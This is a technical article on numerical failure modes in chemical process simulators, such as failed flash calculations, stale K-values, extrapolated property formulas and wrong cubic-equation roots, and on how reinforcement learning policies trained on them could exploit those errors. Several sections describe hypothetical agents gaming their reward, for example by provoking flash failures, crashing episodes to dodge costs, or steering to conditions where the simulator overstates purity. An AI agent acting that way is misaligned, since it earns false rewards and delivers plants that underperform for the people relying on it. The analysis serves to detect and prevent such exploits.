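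The program cannot try every composition, so it searches for low points from two starting guesses. One guess resembles a vapour, with amounts Kᵢzᵢ, and the other a liquid, with amounts zᵢ/Kᵢ. If the search finds a composition that lowers the Gibbs energy, that composition is also a good starting guess for the flash.

Both the test and the flash can end in a trivial solution, in which the two phases are identical. All K-values are then 1, so every term of the Rachford-Rice equation is zero and any value of V satisfies it. This is a hazard when the same equation of state describes both phases, because identical compositions then have identical properties and satisfy the equations whether or not the mixture really splits.

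### Where the calculation fails

At a mixture's critical point, vapour and liquid become indistinguishable, and successive substitution converges much more slowly near this point. In *The isothermal flash problem. Part II. Phase-split calculation*, Michelsen (1982) calculated the factors by which the error shrinks per iteration for a natural gas mixture with a critical point at 203.1 K and 58.1 atmospheres. The last column of the table gives the number of iterations needed to make the error ten billion times smaller, estimated from these factors.

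| Temperature (K) | Pressure (atm) | Share of error left after each iteration | Iterations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 165.5 | 20.0 | 0.133 | 12 |
| 187.6 | 40.0 | 0.307 | 20 |
| 196.4 | 50.0 | 0.739 | 77 |
| 202.56 | 57.41 | 0.997 | about 7,700 |

A program that allows 50 iterations would succeed easily in the first row and fail in the last. The methanol column is unlikely to fail this way because it runs far below methanol's critical temperature of about 240 °C. High-pressure gas plants can operate much closer to a critical point.

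Flash calculations fail differently near phase boundaries. Michelsen often found that when a mixture had only just begun to boil, the early K-values gave no solution for the vapour fraction V between 0 and 1. If the program continued, it searched for a second liquid instead of the small amount of vapour that was present, and could end in the trivial solution, where both phases have the same composition. A program that treats this result as proof of a single phase will miss the vapour.

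Poor starting guesses make both problems worse. Guesses from Wilson's formula work well for hydrocarbons at low pressure but can be far off at high pressure. Some programs save time by starting from an earlier result, which the open-source library thermo offers as an option. This works well when conditions change slowly, but a partly trained policy may open a valve fully in one step and close it in the next, making the earlier result a poor starting guess.

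A flash calculation can reach the wrong answer even when it starts from a good guess. Many equations of state are cubic, and *Accelerating Flash Calculation through Deep Learning Methods* (2018) explains that a two-component flash can produce three roots for the vapour and three for the liquid. Choosing the wrong pair gives an unstable or metastable solution.

Better algorithms prevent most of these failures. Michelsen combined the stability test with a few accelerated substitution steps, then used Newton's method where necessary. The procedure converged for every vapour-liquid mixture he tried, and no point in his natural gas example needed more than four Newton iterations. But he warned that the usual stability search was most likely to miss a phase split near a critical point, and proposed additional searches there. The risk in training therefore depends on the algorithm and on how the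 program handles the few calculations that still fail.

### Keeping old K-values

Suppose a simulator keeps the last converged K-values whenever a flash fails. This example is hypothetical, and no commercial simulator is known to work this way between time steps. The open-source library NeqSim does something similar within a single flash, restoring the previous K-values if an iteration raises the Gibbs energy, according to its *TPflash Algorithm Documentation*.

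The vessel starts with the equal mixture and K-values of 2 and 0.5. At a fixed temperature, the K-values of an ideal mixture are inversely proportional to pressure, so they fall to 1.6 and 0.4 if the pressure rises by a quarter. The sum Σ Kᵢzᵢ is then exactly 1, which means the mixture is at its boiling point and contains no vapour. With the old K-values, the simulator still calculates that half of it is vapour.

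| Pressure relative to start | True K-values | Vapour (% of mixture) | Light component in vapour (%) | Light component leaving as vapour (mol per 100 mol of mixture) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2.50 and 0.625 | 100 | 50 | 50.0 |
| 0.90 | 2.22 and 0.556 | 72 | 59 | 42.4 |
| 1.00 | 2.00 and 0.500 | 50 | 67 | 33.3 |
| 1.10 | 1.82 and 0.455 | 31 | 73 | 22.2 |
| 1.25 | 1.60 and 0.400 | 0 | – | 0 |

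When the flash fails, the simulator returns the values in the middle row at every pressure. If the plant sells the light component and needs the vapour at high pressure, a policy gains by raising the pressure. With a 10 per cent increase, the simulator overstates the yield by half. If the product must be at least 60 per cent light component, the policy can gain by lowering the pressure instead, because the simulator still reports 67 per cent when the true figure has dropped below the limit.

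To keep collecting this reward, the policy has to keep the flash failing. It can do this, for example, by changing the pressure so abruptly that the old K-values become a bad starting guess. If the next flash starts from the same values, it may fail again, and the false vapour remains until a flash succeeds. The policy then has to cause another failure.

To detect the error, an engineer has to recalculate the K-values at the current pressure and compare them with the ones the simulator used. A material balance will not reveal it. The formulas for xᵢ and yᵢ are derived from that balance, so the two phases add up to the original mixture whatever the K-values are.

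### Assuming a single phase

Another response is to treat the whole mixture as vapour or as liquid. In the process simulator SuperPro Designer, the user can specify what percentage goes to the vapour and liquid streams when the flash fails, and the defaults are 0 or 100, according to the *Flash Evaporation* page of Intelligen's manual.

Suppose a vessel sends its vapour to a flare, and the reward function penalises every mole burned. If the vessel holds an equimolar mixture of two components with K-values of 2 and 0.5, half of the mixture would be lost. If the flash calculation fails and the program treats the whole mixture as liquid, the calculated loss drops to zero. A policy could then increase its reward by holding the vessel at conditions where the calculation fails, even though the flare on the real plant would still burn the vapour.

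A policy rewarded for purity gains little from this fallback, because the single stream has the same composition as the feed and nothing is separated. A fallback that lowers the reward removes the incentive to make the flash calculation fail, but which fallback does this depends on the reward function. Sending everything to the vapour would discourage the policy with the flare but might help one rewarded for selling vapour by volume.

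A program can also assume a single phase when no calculation has failed. To save time, NeqSim skips the rest of its main stability analysis if Wilson's formula gives K-values within about 1 per cent of 1 for all components. It treats the mixture as stable because such a mixture is probably near or above its critical point. Intelligen's *Flash Solver Numerical Options Dialog* describes an adjustable threshold for deciding that a mixture is all liquid or all vapour. These shortcuts are sensible, but they replace a calculation with a rule, and a policy can reach the conditions where that rule takes effect.

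### Accepting an unfinished result

Some programs continue with the best answer they have when a flash calculation doesn't converge. NeqSim's two-phase loop ends when the K-values converge or after 50 iterations, and in both cases the documented procedure goes on to the final phase checks. For mixtures that may form more than two phases, NeqSim loosens its tolerance by a factor of 100 after every 50 iterations. After 150 iterations, it accepts an error a million times larger than at the start, but still only about one in a million.

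If a flash calculation starts from the previous time step's values and stops before converging, it can return nearly the same values. In the last row of the natural gas table, 50 iterations of plain substitution leave 86 per cent of the initial error.

A flash calculation can also meet its tolerance and still be inaccurate. When each iteration leaves 99.7 per cent of the error, the remaining error is about 330 times the latest change. A program that stops at a change of one in 100,000 may therefore have K-values that are wrong by 0.3 per cent. Near a critical point, where all K-values are close to 1, an error of this size can greatly change the calculated split between vapour and liquid. For example, an equal mixture with K-values of 1.05 and 0.952 is half vapour, but raising both by 0.3 per cent makes it all vapour and lowering both by 0.3 per cent makes it all liquid. Since the two phases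 are almost identical there, the error affects the reward mainly if the plant sells or charges for them separately. *PTFlash*'s much stricter tolerance would keep the error in the K-values to about three in a million.

Programs usually attach a warning to doubtful results, but a result with a warning may still be good. In the simulation forum thread *Equilibrium calculation warnings*, hiren asked about such messages, and the moderator replied that the default flash had failed at some point during the calculation. Because the reactor had still solved, either a later iteration had succeeded or the backup method had worked.

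Other warnings are more serious. *Steam Methane Reformer* (asma1411, 2021) quotes a HYSYS message that reaction calculations in a dynamic simulation had missed their tolerance. The message suggested reviewing the reactions and considering looser settings, including an option to accept the best results available. It concerned reactions, but the same choice arises when a flash fails, and the run can continue with results that miss the stated tolerance. A training program that reads only the reward ignores all such warnings, whereas Chemical Processing's *Prevent Simulation Meltdowns* advises engineers not to ignore them because, although most are innocuous, some indicate major problems in the model.

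### When crashing pays

If a simulator error ends the episode early, the size of the penalty determines whether a policy scores higher by causing a crash. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1 and a full episode lasts 100 steps. A policy that finishes the episode scores −100. A policy that makes the flash calculation fail at step 5 and receives a penalty of 20 scores −5 − 20 = −25, so training will favour the crash.

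The penalty must exceed 95 to make crashing at step 5 worse than finishing the episode, or 99 if the policy can crash at step 1. Discounting lowers these thresholds because it gives less weight to the steps that the crash avoids. With γ = 0.99, a penalty of about 61 is enough to deter the crash at step 5.

A fixed penalty for crashing must be large enough for the worst case, which is hard to ensure when the cost per step varies. If each step costs 3 units instead of 1 during a disturbance, the policy may again lower its total cost by crashing. One remedy is to add the highest possible step cost for every step a crashed episode missed, so that crashing never scores better than continuing. But a very large penalty can make the policy avoid profitable conditions near a phase boundary where the flash occasionally fails. Making the flash more reliable solves both problems.

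Studies that use reinforcement learning to design plants commonly penalize failed simulations. In these studies, the trained program, or agent, chooses equipment and its settings, and a steady-state simulator calculates the result. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating process synthesis with reinforcement learning*, trained agents in DWSIM to design a plant with reactors, distillation columns, heat exchangers and recycle streams. They used the scoring rules from Gao (2023), *Transfer learning for process design with reinforcement learning*. Under these rules, an unfinished design earns 0 as long as the simulation converges, a failed simulation ends the episode with a reward of −10 million euros, and a finished design earns its annual profit.

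If a finished design loses money, the training program divides the loss by 10 to encourage exploration. This also reduces the incentive to crash the simulation. A design that loses 50 million euros a year scores −5 million, which is still better than the score for a crash. Only a design that loses more than 100 million euros a year scores worse.

Gao and colleagues report that, early in training, agents without prior training tended to add many unnecessary heat exchangers, partly because these cost little and partly because they converged easily. The solver therefore affected the agents' behaviour, but this was not an exploit, because the heat exchangers produced no false profits and the agents were avoiding failures instead of provoking them. The habit faded with training. The best design from the same group had two reactors, two columns and a recycle stream, with no heat exchanger.

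Gao and colleagues also trained some agents on simplified process models before moving them to DWSIM. Three of the five groups trained this way reached an average of 60 million euros in fewer episodes than agents that started in DWSIM. But some of what the agents learned from the simplified models did not suit DWSIM. One group's best design included two unnecessary reactors after distillation columns.

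### Training in Aspen Plus

van Kalmthout, Midgley and Franke (2022), in *Synthesis of Separation Processes with Reinforcement Learning*, published unusually detailed figures on convergence. They connected an agent to Aspen Plus, a widely used commercial simulator for steady-state design. Its task was to separate a mixture of six hydrocarbons, from ethane to pentane, into products with a purity of at least 95 per cent.

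The agent took one stream at a time and decided whether to send it to a new distillation column. If it did, it chose the number of stages, the feed position, the condenser pressure, and how much liquid and vapour to return to the column. Aspen Plus then simulated the column. The reward was the revenue from sufficiently pure products minus the annual cost of the column and any penalties. The penalty was 10 million euros for a flowsheet error and 5 million for each physically senseless result, such as a reboiler hotter than its steam.

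Training used soft actor-critic, a method that rewards varied actions as well as high returns. The standard agent completed 10,151 episodes in almost 194 hours, or about 69 seconds per episode. A second version updated the agent four times per episode.

| | Standard agent | Four updates per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 10,151 | 9,405 |
| Duration (hours) | 194 | 161 |
| Aspen runs with convergence errors | 0.01% | 0.03% |
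| Aspen runs that lost contact | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Converged with warnings | 23.8% | 35.4% |
| Converged without warnings | 76.0% | 64.4% |
| Average profit (million euros a year) | 384 | 457 |
| Highest profit (million euros a year) | 1,311 | 856 |

van Kalmthout and colleagues take the low error rate as a sign that the agent almost always chose actions the simulator could solve. The reward function gave it little reason to do otherwise. In one of their hand-built designs, four columns cost 107 million euros a year, or about 27 million each. A column that produced nothing saleable could therefore cost more than the 10 million penalty for an error. But the agent could also leave a stream alone at no cost, which was better than either.

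The low error rate counts only the runs in which Aspen Plus reported a failure, so it does not show that the other results were correct. A calculation can converge to a wrong answer without triggering an error. *Reliable Phase Stability Analysis for Asymmetric Models* found two published phase-equilibrium results that were not stable. If specialists can publish such a result without noticing, an automated training program can also accept one.

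The warnings leave more room for doubt because the study does not list their types or compare the profits of runs with and without them. At one Aspen run per episode, 23.8 per cent would be about 2,400 runs with warnings, and many episodes probably included several runs. Most of the warnings may have been as harmless as one reporting that a backup flash had worked.

The agent with more updates received more warnings and earned a higher average profit, as one would expect if it had learned to exploit doubtful results. But the same pattern could arise without any exploit, because columns with many stages or extreme flow ratios may produce purer products and also be harder to solve. The agent's highest profit was 35 per cent lower than the other agent's, which is evidence against an exploit. The comparison also covers only one reported training run of each version, and chance can make two such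 runs differ considerably.

Neither agent beat the hand-built designs, which earned 1,445 and 1,398 million euros a year. No impossibly high profit appeared, as it might have with a large exploit, but a small exploit could still be present. It would most likely be at the purity limit, where a slight error in the K-values could raise a stream's calculated purity from 94.9 to 95 per cent, allowing it to sell at full price instead of earning nothing. Rerunning the profitable designs from new starting guesses and with stricter tolerances would show whether their profits depended on such errors.

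The study also provides little direct evidence about control policies, because it concerns steady-state design. The agent chose each column once and did not operate it over time, so it could not provoke the same failure every few seconds or hold a vessel at a convenient pressure. An engineer can also check a finished design before anyone builds it, whereas a control policy keeps producing new actions after transfer.

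### Other ways of handling failure

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Process Synthesis* (Midgley, 2020) presented Distillation Gym, a training environment that uses the free simulators COCO and ChemSep. Midgley also co-wrote the Aspen Plus study, which built on this project. In both, an agent adds columns one by one, and its reward is product revenue minus annual cost. The procedure published in 2020 simulates each new column and then calculates the reward, with no step for failed simulations. Software that follows this procedure without checking whether a column converged may calculate the reward from whatever numbers remain in the product streams. These could include the results of an earlier column, which would be the steady-state equivalent of reusing old K-values.

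Midgley's published results show no sign that the agent was selling material that never entered the plant. The first test problem separates benzene, toluene and p-xylene. At the stated prices, the whole feed would be worth about 14.5 million dollars a year, and the best design had a revenue of 13.17 million. That revenue is also within 1 per cent of the value calculated from the stated recovery of each product, if the plant runs 8,000 hours a year, a common assumption in plant economics. The same holds for the second problem, a hydrocarbon mixture with a best revenue of 1,588 million dollars. These comparisons cannot show whether the columns could achieve the simulated purities.

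Wider surveys treat failed simulations mainly as an obstacle to training. *Deep reinforcement learning for process design* (Gao and Schweidtmann, 2023) reviews studies that used Aspen Plus, COCO, DWSIM, UniSim and other simulators. It attributes frequent convergence problems to agents that start from random behaviour, and notes that standard methods penalise forbidden designs but cannot rule them out. It does not discuss false rewards from failed calculations. Agents could easily exploit such rewards unnoticed, since the published studies mostly report profits, training times and sometimes convergence rates.

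*Context is all you need* (Schäfer, Krinke and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the chemical company BASF that handles failed simulations without a penalty. The system uses a large language model to build simulations in Chemasim, BASF's own program, and does not train a policy to maximise a reward. The model makes one change, runs the simulation and checks whether it converged. It stores the result as the starting guess for the next run only if the simulation converged. For a new column, it first fixes the reflux ratio and the bottom flow, which make the column easier to solve, and replaces them with purity targets once the column works.

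A reinforcement learning environment could withhold product revenue until the simulation converges and never carry a failed result forward. This would prevent a policy from earning revenue from old K-values. The environment would still accept a flash that converged to the wrong phases, or one that converged correctly but used K-values from a formula applied outside its fitted range.

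## Property formulas used outside their fitted range

A flash calculation can converge to the right number of phases and still give wrong results if its K-values come from a formula used outside its fitted temperature range. Outside that range, property formulas usually return smooth, plausible numbers instead of failing visibly, and a policy gains wherever the errors favour it. Engineers who use conventional optimisers already guard against such errors, but no published study appears to document a trained policy exploiting one.

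### How engineers build a property package

Researchers obtain the constants in a property package by adjusting them until a formula matches measurements, such as the vapour pressure of benzene at a series of temperatures. Handbooks collect the constants, and software developers copy them into simulators. According to its source code, an older property package in IDAES, an open-source framework for process modelling, takes its formulas for pure chemicals from a 1987 handbook.

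Tables of correlation constants often print the valid range next to the constants. O'Reilly's *Vapor Pressures*, a textbook appendix, gives constants for benzene that are valid from 280 to 377 K. A program will still use them at 500 K unless someone has programmed the limits. In *Confronting the thermodynamics knowledge gap*, a course for chemical engineering students, Paoli, Inguva and colleagues (2023) warn that such correlations are for interpolation, because their accuracy can degrade quickly beyond the data.

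### Vapour pressure: water at 400 °C

The Antoine equation is the usual formula for vapour pressure:

log₁₀ P = A − B / (C + T)

Frostburg State University's *What is the Antoine equation?* (1999) describes the equation as a simple three-parameter fit to measurements over a restricted temperature range. The reference page *Antoine equation* gives A = 8.07131, B = 1730.63 and C = 233.426 for water between 1 and 100 °C, with P in millimetres of mercury and T in degrees Celsius. The course notebook *Vapor Liquid Equilibrium for Pure Components* uses the same constants. Both sources also give a second set for temperatures up to 374 °C, water's critical point, because one set cannot fit the whole vapour-pressure curve.

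At 400 °C, the first set gives log₁₀ P = 8.07131 − 1730.63/633.426 = 5.339, or about 291 bar. Liquid water does not exist at that temperature, so it has no vapour pressure. A reader cannot detect the error from the value alone, because it lies on a smooth continuation of the curve.

| Temperature (°C) | Constants for 1–100 °C (bar) | Constants for 99–374 °C (bar) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.013 | 1.019 | −0.5% |
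| 200 | 15.97 | 15.52 | +2.9% |
| 300 | 89.5 | 86.9 | +3.0% |
| 374 | 222.4 | 217.3 | +2.3% |
| 400 | 291.1 | 285.2 | no liquid exists |

Water at 400 °C and 300 bar is a single supercritical fluid and does not condense. A simulator that extrapolates its vapour-pressure formula to 400 °C will condense it anyway, because 300 bar exceeds the calculated vapour pressure. If the simulator also uses the latent heat of water at 100 °C, a policy rewarded for delivering heat at 400 °C can compress steam to 300 bar and be rewarded for 2,257 kJ per kilogram.

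Programming the range limits into a formula helps, but it can create a new artifact where two ranges meet. The function in the course notebook switches from one set of constants to the other at 100 °C. Just below that temperature it returns 760.1 mmHg, and at 100 °C it returns 764.3. No temperature gives 762 mmHg, an ordinary atmospheric pressure, so a program that searches for the boiling point at that pressure will never find it. The bottom of the methanol column, where nearly pure water boils close to atmospheric pressure, would operate at this gap. The simulator would then have to handle the failed calculation, with the same consequences as a failed flash.

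### Heat capacity and latent heat

Simulators often calculate heat capacity as a polynomial in temperature,

c = a₀ + a₁T + a₂T² + a₃T³ + …

and integrate it to get the enthalpy. Trummler, Glatzle and colleagues (2022), in *Thermodynamic modeling for numerical simulations based on the generalized cubic equation*, use polynomials with seven or nine coefficients published by NASA. They caution that each polynomial suits only certain temperatures and that crossing from one range to the next smoothly takes care.

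As the temperature rises past the fitted range, the highest power of T increasingly determines a polynomial formula's value. For example, an invented gas might have a heat capacity of c = 20 + 0.06T − 0.00003T² joules per mole per kelvin, fitted between 300 and 1,000 K. Within that range, the heat capacity rises realistically from about 35 to 50. Above 1,000 K, the squared term pulls it back down, to 20 at 2,000 K. Above about 2,290 K it is negative, so the gas would get hotter as it lost heat.

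If the true heat capacity stays at or above 50 J/(mol·K), heating a mole of this gas from 1,000 to 2,000 K takes at least 50 kJ, but the simulator calculates 40 kJ. A policy that pays for fuel and earns money from hot gas therefore avoids paying for at least a fifth of the heat required. It cannot increase this gain by repeatedly heating and cooling the same gas, because cooling releases only the 40 kJ that was added.

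A policy can gain energy by repeating a cycle if the property package takes heat capacities and latent heat from inconsistent formulas. Suppose the package uses heat capacities of 4.2 kJ per kilogram and degree for water and 2.0 for steam. It also uses a latent heat of 2,257 kJ per kilogram at every temperature, although that value is correct only at 100 °C. The policy evaporates a kilogram of water at 100 °C, brings the steam to 150 °C, condenses it there and cools the water back to 100 °C. The simulated water takes in 2,257 + 100 = 2,357 kJ, as heat or compression work, and gives out 2,257 + 210 = 2,467 kJ, so each cycle creates 110 kJ from nothing. The real latent heat falls to about 2,114 kJ per kilogram at 150 °C, which removes the gain.

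### Activity coefficients and missing azeotropes

For liquid mixtures at moderate pressure, simulators commonly calculate the vapour from

yᵢ p = xᵢ γᵢ Pᵢ(T)

where p is the pressure in the vessel, Pᵢ the vapour pressure of pure component i, and γᵢ its activity coefficient. An ideal mixture has γᵢ = 1, which gives Raoult's law. A value above 1 means that the component evaporates more readily from the mixture than its share of the liquid would suggest.

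The activity coefficients come from another fitted formula. Bubel, Seidel and Bortz (2025), in *A Machine Learning-Fueled Modelfluid for Flowsheet Optimization*, use the Margules model, which for two components is

ln γ₁ = x₂² [A₁₂ + 2(A₂₁ − A₁₂) x₁]

A₁₂ is the value of ln γ₁ when almost no component 1 is present, and A₂₁ is the same for component 2. The formula has no temperature term, so constants fitted at one temperature are used unchanged at all others. Bubel and colleagues accept this as a simplification. The Wilson model, which Paoli and colleagues teach, includes temperature through a factor exp(−Δλ/RT) with a fitted energy Δλ. It can also become inaccurate when the program uses it far from the data it was fitted to.

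Such drift matters most at an azeotrope, a composition at which vapour and liquid are identical, so that ordinary distillation cannot go past it. Whether a mixture has one depends on the relative volatility α, the K-value of the lighter component divided by that of the heavier. An azeotrope occurs where α = 1. If both Margules constants equal A, then

ln α = ln(P₁/P₂) + A(1 − 2x₁)

With a vapour-pressure ratio P₁/P₂ of 1.5 and A = 0.45, the relative volatility α reaches 1 when the liquid is 95 per cent light component, and the column cannot make a purer product. With A = 0.30, α never drops below 1.11, so the azeotrope vanishes. The activity coefficients at extreme dilution differ by only 14 per cent between the two cases, at 1.57 and 1.35. If the true value of A at the column's pressure is 0.45 but the package supplies 0.30 from data taken at another pressure, a policy can sell simulated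 product at 99 per cent purity that no ordinary column could make.

Bubel and colleagues warn of the opposite error, in which a badly fitted activity model can make a standard test indicate an azeotrope that does not exist. Like the false oscillations of explicit Euler, a false azeotrope lowers the reward, so a policy would learn to avoid it.

### How a column amplifies a small error

An error of 3 per cent in a vapour pressure looks harmless, but a distillation column applies it at every stage. At total reflux, when all the condensed vapour returns to the column and no product leaves, each stage multiplies the ratio of light to heavy component by α. Over N stages this gives the Fenske equation,

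[x_D / (1 − x_D)] / [x_B / (1 − x_B)] = α^N

where x_D and x_B are the light fractions at the top and bottom. The left side is the separation factor.

For a column with 50 stages and a relative volatility α of 1.10, the separation factor is 117. For α = 1.13 it is 451, about 3.8 times as large. If the column separates equally well at both ends, the purity rises from 91.6 to 95.5 per cent. If the product must be 95 per cent pure to be sold, a 2.7 per cent error in α therefore makes an unsaleable product appear saleable. That error is slightly smaller than the error from using the low-temperature Antoine constants for water at 200 °C.

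The Fenske equation gives the best separation a column could achieve. A working column separates less because it draws off product and so runs at finite reflux. The error in α also makes the simulator underestimate the cost of steam. For a boiling feed with equal parts of the two components and a 95 per cent pure distillate, raising α from 1.10 to 1.13 lowers the minimum reflux from 17.9 to 13.7 times the distillate flow. At minimum reflux, the simulated reboiler then produces 22 per cent less vapour.

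A policy can exploit such an error by raising the column's pressure, which raises the boiling temperature on every stage and can take it outside the formula's fitted range. Suppose the true relative volatility, α, is 1.10 at all pressures, but the package returns 1.10 only where engineers took their data and 1.13 at a higher pressure. The policy learns to raise the pressure, and the real plant's product is 91.6 per cent pure. An extrapolated formula is as likely to understate α as to overstate it, but training does not favour conditions where α is understated.

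### Cubic equations and their three roots

At high pressure, simulators usually calculate both phases from one equation of state. Most of these equations are cubic in the volume. Trummler and colleagues write the common ones in a single form:

p = RT / (v − b) − aα / [(v + δ₁b)(v + δ₂b)]

Here v is the volume of one mole, R is the gas constant, a and b are constants calculated from the critical temperature and pressure, and α is now a correction for temperature. The Soave-Redlich-Kwong equation has δ₁ = 1 and δ₂ = 0, and the Peng-Robinson equation has δ₁ = 1 + √2 and δ₂ = 1 − √2.

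Below the critical temperature, the pressure given by the equation falls, rises and falls again as the volume grows, whereas the pressure of a real fluid stays constant while the liquid boils. LibreTexts' *A Cubic Equation of State* explains this for the older van der Waals equation. A single pressure can therefore correspond to three volumes, which programs find by solving for the compressibility factor Z = pv/RT. The smallest root describes a liquid, the largest describes a vapour, and the middle one is unstable and has no physical meaning.

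The program chooses between liquid and vapour by comparing their Gibbs energies and keeping the phase with the lower value. The table gives the three roots of the Peng-Robinson equation for propane at 300 K and 8 bar, calculated from propane's critical temperature and pressure.

| Root | Z | Density (kg/m³) | Enthalpy relative to vapour (kJ/mol) | Gibbs energy relative to vapour (kJ/mol) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
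| Liquid | 0.028 | 507 | −15.0 | 0.45 |
| Middle | 0.097 | 146 | −6.2 | 1.18 |
| Vapour | 0.857 | 16.5 | 0 | 0 |

Vapour is the correct choice here, by a margin of only 0.45 kJ per mole. A program that takes the liquid root makes the propane 31 times as dense and removes 15 kJ per mole, as if a condenser had liquefied it. Raising the pressure of a kilogram by 1 bar then takes about 0.2 kJ of work instead of 6. A policy penalized for compression work would benefit from any condition in which the program makes this mistake.

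A program could choose the wrong root by searching only near the previous one, which is faster than finding all three. If propane starts as a liquid at 12 bar and the policy lowers the pressure to 8 bar, the search can stay on the liquid root even though real propane would boil. Some programs don't compare the roots at all. Trummler and colleagues mention the option of always taking the largest root, which usually describes the vapour. Under that rule, the program treats liquid propane as gas wherever three roots exist, so a policy could obtain gas without supplying the heat needed to evaporate the liquid.

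Even the rule that the smallest root is the liquid needs a check that the volume v exceeds b, roughly the volume of the molecules themselves. At very high or very low pressures, the smallest root can fall short of that. For n-dodecane, a component of diesel-like fuels, at 80 bar and 1,097 to 1,500 K, Trummler and colleagues found large errors without the check. With the check, one of their equations was off by about 2.5 per cent.

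A program may also try to evaluate a phase for which the equation of state has no root. *Applications of Complex Domain in Vapor−Liquid Equilibrium Calculations Using a Cubic Equation* (Zhao and Saha, 1998) proposes a method that identifies false roots and supplies a "pseudo root" when the requested phase is infeasible. Such a substitute can help an iteration get past a difficult point, but it does not describe a real fluid, so the final result should not depend on it.

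### Keeping optimisers on the right root

The choice of root affects conventional optimisers more directly. Equation-oriented optimisation treats all the plant's equations as constraints and adjusts all variables together to minimise cost. If the cubic equation is the only condition on Z, the optimiser can use whichever of the three roots makes the plant cheapest. Selecting the root with if-else rules in a separate subroutine creates jumps, which cause trouble for gradient-based solvers.

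*An Equation-Oriented Approach for Handling Thermodynamics Based On Cubic Equation of State* (Kamath, Grossmann and Biegler, 2010) replaced those rules with constraints on derivatives. If the cubic equation is f(Z) = 0, the slope f′ is negative at the middle root and positive at the other two, so requiring f′ ≥ 0 excludes the middle root. The second derivative f″ is negative at the liquid root and positive at the vapour root. For propane in the table, f″ changes sign at Z = 0.33, well away from both roots.

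Kamath and colleagues proved that such constraints can isolate each root. In their tests the optimiser always found the right one, and it worked fairly well from different starting points. They relax the constraints when a phase disappears, since the equation may then have no root that meets them. They give smoothness and convergence as their reasons for the method, and do not describe an optimiser that got a better objective value from a wrong root. Their work does show that an optimiser needs explicit help to stay on the physical branch of a property formula, though theirs is a different kind of optimiser from a trained policy.

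*Optimization of an Air Separation Column Using a Complementarity-Based Vapor-Liquid Equilibrium Formulation* (2022) extended the idea to a whole column, minimising its heat duty under purity limits with a formulation in which only the correct root affects the solution. The method is now part of IDAES. According to IDAES's *Cubic Smooth Vapor-Liquid Equilibrium Formulation (CubicComplementarityVLE)*, optimisation may push a stream into or out of the two-phase region even when the user knows which phases were present at the start. When only one phase exists, the program solves the equilibrium at the point where the other would just begin to form.

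This formulation has a small artifact of its own, a false flow in phases that should be absent. It contains conditions of the form min(s, F) = 0, where F is the flow of a phase and s is the distance in temperature from the region where that phase exists. To avoid a sharp corner, IDAES replaces the minimum with a smooth function with a parameter ε. Setting that function to zero gives s × F = ε²/4, so F is never exactly zero. With ε = 0.01, a liquid 0.1 degrees below its boiling point has a false vapour flow of 0.00025 units. A larger ε makes the problem easier to solve but the phase boundary less accurate, so IDAES recommends solving first with a large value and then again with a smaller one.

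Yang, Yang and Du (2023), in *A Novel Perspective Process Simulation Framework Based on Automatic Differentiation*, suggest that derivative constraints may work less well for more complex equations of state, and instead calculate the liquid and vapour roots from separate formulas. A training simulator could use either approach. An equation-oriented optimiser can pick a root itself, whereas a policy can only steer the plant to conditions where the simulator picks the wrong one, so a derivative test inside the property package would protect against both problems.

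### An optimiser that designs its own fluid

Bubel and colleagues wanted to separate acetone and chloroform, which form an azeotrope, by adding an entrainer, a third chemical that changes how the mixture boils. Choosing an entrainer usually means testing many candidates. They instead described it by a few property values, including its boiling temperature, heat of vaporisation and activity coefficients at extreme dilution, and let an optimiser vary these continuously.

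Bubel and colleagues began with benzene as the entrainer in a three-column flowsheet and found the lowest heat duty for each total number of stages. They then fixed the stages and optimised the entrainer's properties to reduce the duty further, which produced 23 hypothetical fluids. They used these results to rank real chemicals by a linear estimate of the heat duty each would need. Only this step used machine learning, in the form of a method called matrix completion that predicted activity coefficients for unmeasured pairs of chemicals. They checked the ranking against a full optimisation of 39 candidates and found it particularly accurate near the top.

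One study added constraints on a hypothetical fluid to "prevent the optimizer from exploiting model artifacts". The liquid had to remain a single phase at every composition on a test grid, and the system had to stay below its critical temperature, estimated as 1.5 times the boiling temperature in kelvin. The heat of vaporisation had to be between 10 and 62 kJ per mole, partly to avoid unhelpful solutions in which it was close to zero.

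One of the 23 fluids is exactly at the lower limit. It boils at 96 °C with a heat of vaporisation of 10 kJ per mole, and the plant using it has 39 stages and a duty of 11.1 kW. In a real fluid, the Clausius-Clapeyron equation links the heat of vaporisation to the steepness of the vapour-pressure curve. This fluid's published features imply a curve that would require about 39 kJ per mole, nearly four times the value the optimiser used.

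This comes close to an exploit, since the optimiser chose a fluid that takes little heat to boil but is thermodynamically impossible. The benefit was probably small, because another of the fluids, with 26.3 kJ per mole and 42 stages, needed only slightly more heat, 11.8 kW. Repeating the optimisation with the two properties linked would show whether the duty rises.

Bubel and colleagues found other artifacts when they compared their simplified fluid model with a more detailed one on all 848 two-component mixtures in their database. They calculated each mixture's boiling temperature and vapour composition at equal proportions and 1 bar. The two models agreed closely for the vast majority, but a few mixtures had large errors. Some of these errors, such as those for triethyl phosphate with bicyclohexyl, arose because the detailed model itself gave unphysical equilibrium curves. The curves came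 from the detailed model's fitted parameters, and Bubel and colleagues do not trace them to the machine-learned predictions.

The faulty mixtures were hard to filter out because they were rare and because a mixture that looks sound at 1 bar may be unphysical at 3 bar. Checking every mixture at 20 pressures would mean inspecting nearly 17,000 curves. Some faulty mixtures remained in the published error statistics. A policy that controls a column's pressure carries out a similar search as a side effect of training.

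Machine-learned values caused a more visible problem. The full flowsheet failed to converge for many candidate entrainers, often because the predicted activity coefficients did not fit the formulas for the pure chemicals. Those failures at least removed the candidates from the list, whereas a flowsheet that converges with an unphysical curve gives no warning.

### Why tighter tolerances do not help

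A tighter tolerance makes the solver satisfy the program's equations more closely, but it doesn't make those equations describe the fluid more accurately. For water at 15.52 bar, the Antoine equation gives a boiling temperature of 200.00 °C with the constants for the high temperature range and 198.65 °C with those for the low range. A tighter tolerance adds decimal places to 198.65 but leaves the error of 1.35 degrees unchanged.

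A tighter solver tolerance would not correct the faulty mixtures either, because even an exact solution would reproduce the unphysical curves if the parameters were unchanged. The simulation code of Bubel and colleagues already solves the equilibrium equation to a tolerance of one part in a billion, usually in four to eight iterations. If a solver returns the wrong root of a cubic equation, more precision only gives a more precise value of the wrong density, because each root satisfies the equation exactly.

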